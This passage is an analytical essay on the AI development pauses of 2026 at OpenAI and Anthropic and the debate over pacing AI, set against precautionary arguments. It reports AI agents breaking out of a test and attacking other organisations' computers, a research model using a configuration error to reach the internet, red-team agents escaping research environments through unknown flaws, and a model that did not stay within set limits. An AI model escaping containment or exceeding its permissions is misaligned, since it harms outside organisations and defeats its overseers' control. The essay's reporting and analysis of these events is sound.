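In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke out of a test and attacked other organisations' computers. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by no longer running its most advanced models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then reviewed these jobs one at a time, giving priority to safety research, and restarted those that met stricter security rules.

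OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until 28 August, according to its later *Path to Astra*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued in the meantime. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, then its strongest model, on 3 September.

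OpenAI's second pause was broader and shorter than its first. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped all training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research environments. They succeeded in several ways, using previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI repaired before it restarted training without internet access.

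This bears on More and Kelly's claim that people who halt a technology lose the chance to learn about it. OpenAI learned a good deal because it kept experimenting on models it already had. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a program that compresses data for much of the web, so outsiders also gained from the repair. The repairs may not have been complete, though. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in an earlier review. OpenAI told the groups it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

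OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release to the public in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits that people had set for it, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Other releases continued. In early November, Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) ("Two AI giants call for slower AI research on the same day") lists the launch of GPT-6 Cyber, a model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for its hacking ability.

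Anthropic also had incidents. In August it announced, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended some riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. It took a larger step in the autumn, when it delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, from November to January at the earliest. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement of 30 November, in which he said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and make its behaviour more reliable.

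*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from improving models to safety and security projects. *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* (Sambad English) reports that the company also postponed the general release of some advanced models and restricted internal use of one. But smaller research projects continued, and on 9 November, during the delay, Anthropic announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

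### How much time the pauses cost

OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Its monitoring now adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it monitors, though this varies widely. This extra computing will continue after any pause ends.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" for Anthropic, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it will set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, and adds that this is probably slightly too low. Both can be right, because a company that starts one training run six weeks late may lose half of a three-month lead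 over its rivals. The field loses far less time, since Anthropic's researchers keep working on better methods and everyone else keeps training.

If AI systems powerful enough to be dangerous arrive three days later, so do the cures that depend on systems that powerful. At 170,000 deaths a day, a three-day delay would mean half a million more deaths on the crudest version of Andreessen's charge, which assumes that AI would end death the moment it arrived. Accounting for trials, factories and the many deaths that AI could not prevent makes the figure too small to detect.

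Lifland expects more from another of Amodei's ideas, a waiting period before a company uses a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic applied this throughout the coming acceleration, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants a legally required wait that would start at 60 to 90 days, which Lifland thinks would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. These figures come from one group's model of a process that nobody has observed, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. Still, what a pause covers seems to matter more than how long it lasts.

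A more basic doubt is whether the pause happened as described. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a software developer, points out that no outsider saw Anthropic's original date and none will see the day training starts. The company's products came out on schedule, and it published the news 11 days after its shares began trading. The blogger still believes that Anthropic moved something, because it had already told investors about the delay in October, and companies face legal penalties for making false statements to investors. He also mentions a longer delay that drew less notice. Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of its several-month lead.

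### The argument over pacing

Over the summer, employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories said that society may need "the option to buy time", but that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Because they asked only for the option, even people who doubt the danger could sign.

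Some wanted more. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, a signatory at OpenAI, who compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said survival depended on slowing it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said more cautiously that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to protect itself.

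Amodei's September essay turned the idea into a plan. Companies would first admit outside inspectors with the same access as employees, then companies in democratic countries would agree on common limits, and finally governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. He said that pacing does not mean halting. He thought the six-month pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. But he argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

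This is nearly the opposite of Jonas's advice to act at the start, when there is the least evidence. Amodei has a good case that safety researchers can do more with today's models. But he also reports that progress has sped up sharply since the summer because AI now helps build AI, and that kind of momentum led Jonas to distrust late intervention.

In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes careful developers can make it safe. He objects to treating AI as having a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the chance depends on what developers do. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which the United States could not risk without an agreement with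 China. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible to allow time for negotiations. If they failed, he would have research resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that they would limit how far AI may surpass human intelligence and raise the limit as safety methods improve. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before each increase, which puts the burden of proof on them, contrary to More's proactionary principle. OpenAI added that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future by building it. That position is consistent with Jonas's view, though he would have doubted that a company racing its rivals would act on it.

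President Trump opposes any slowdown. The Associated Press reported in late September that he had promised never to "stifle" AI (*Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*), though the same week he signed a voluntary agreement with six companies on internal controls and outside audits. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). His example shows that a company can be careful without a treaty, but it doesn't address the signatories' worry that a careful company will lose to a careless one.

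UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* ("OpenAI and Anthropic propose slowing AI development") describes other objections. Jensen Huang sees no need to slow down. His company, Nvidia, sells most of the chips for AI and would get fewer orders if there were fewer new models. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of stirring up fear so that regulators would write rules to suit it. The economist Alex Tabarrok answers that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of sight, whereas this argument is very public. A court might also treat competitors as a cartel if they simply agreed among themselves to slow down, so a joint pause probably needs a government's permission.

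### What short pauses cannot show

The events of 2026 count against the idea that caution freezes an industry. During and soon after their pauses, both companies released new models, repaired their security and moved staff to other work. OpenAI's managers faced an obvious risk either way, since stopping could help a rival and continuing could let another model escape, but they still decided within days. The fear also came with a definite action to take, and experiments find that frightening messages work best when they include one.

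This doesn't answer Sunstein's logical objection, because neither company followed a rule against every serious risk. They compared the risks and chose, as he would advise. Nor did they follow Jonas's rule, which would have required them to rule out the bad prognosis first. OpenAI resumed once it had repaired the faults it had found, and Amodei says nobody can reduce the risks to zero. By Jonas's standard, both companies restarted or planned to restart too soon.

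The pauses are also poor evidence about the harm a long halt would do. During pauses of 11 days or six weeks, engineers had plenty of useful repairs to make, and customers kept paying for existing products. By the tenth year of a halt, the easy repairs would be finished and many of the best researchers would have left. No patient could have noticed the pauses of 2026, but by that tenth year patients would be missing treatments that stronger models might have found.

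A worldwide halt would differ from these pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic each chose to stop work running on its own computers and could start again at any time. Both wanted to resume, as did the biologists who stopped their own experiments before the Asilomar meeting. Nobody had to inspect a foreign data centre, punish violators or persuade a government to lift a ban. The pauses therefore provide no evidence about Bostrom's warning that a badly designed pause might drive development into secret or never end.

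Anthropic may soon provide a slightly harder test. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if the company's safety work is not good enough by January, while its rivals remain free to train. If he does, investors and competitors will learn how much one company is willing to lose for the sake of caution, but not whether governments could make every company stop.
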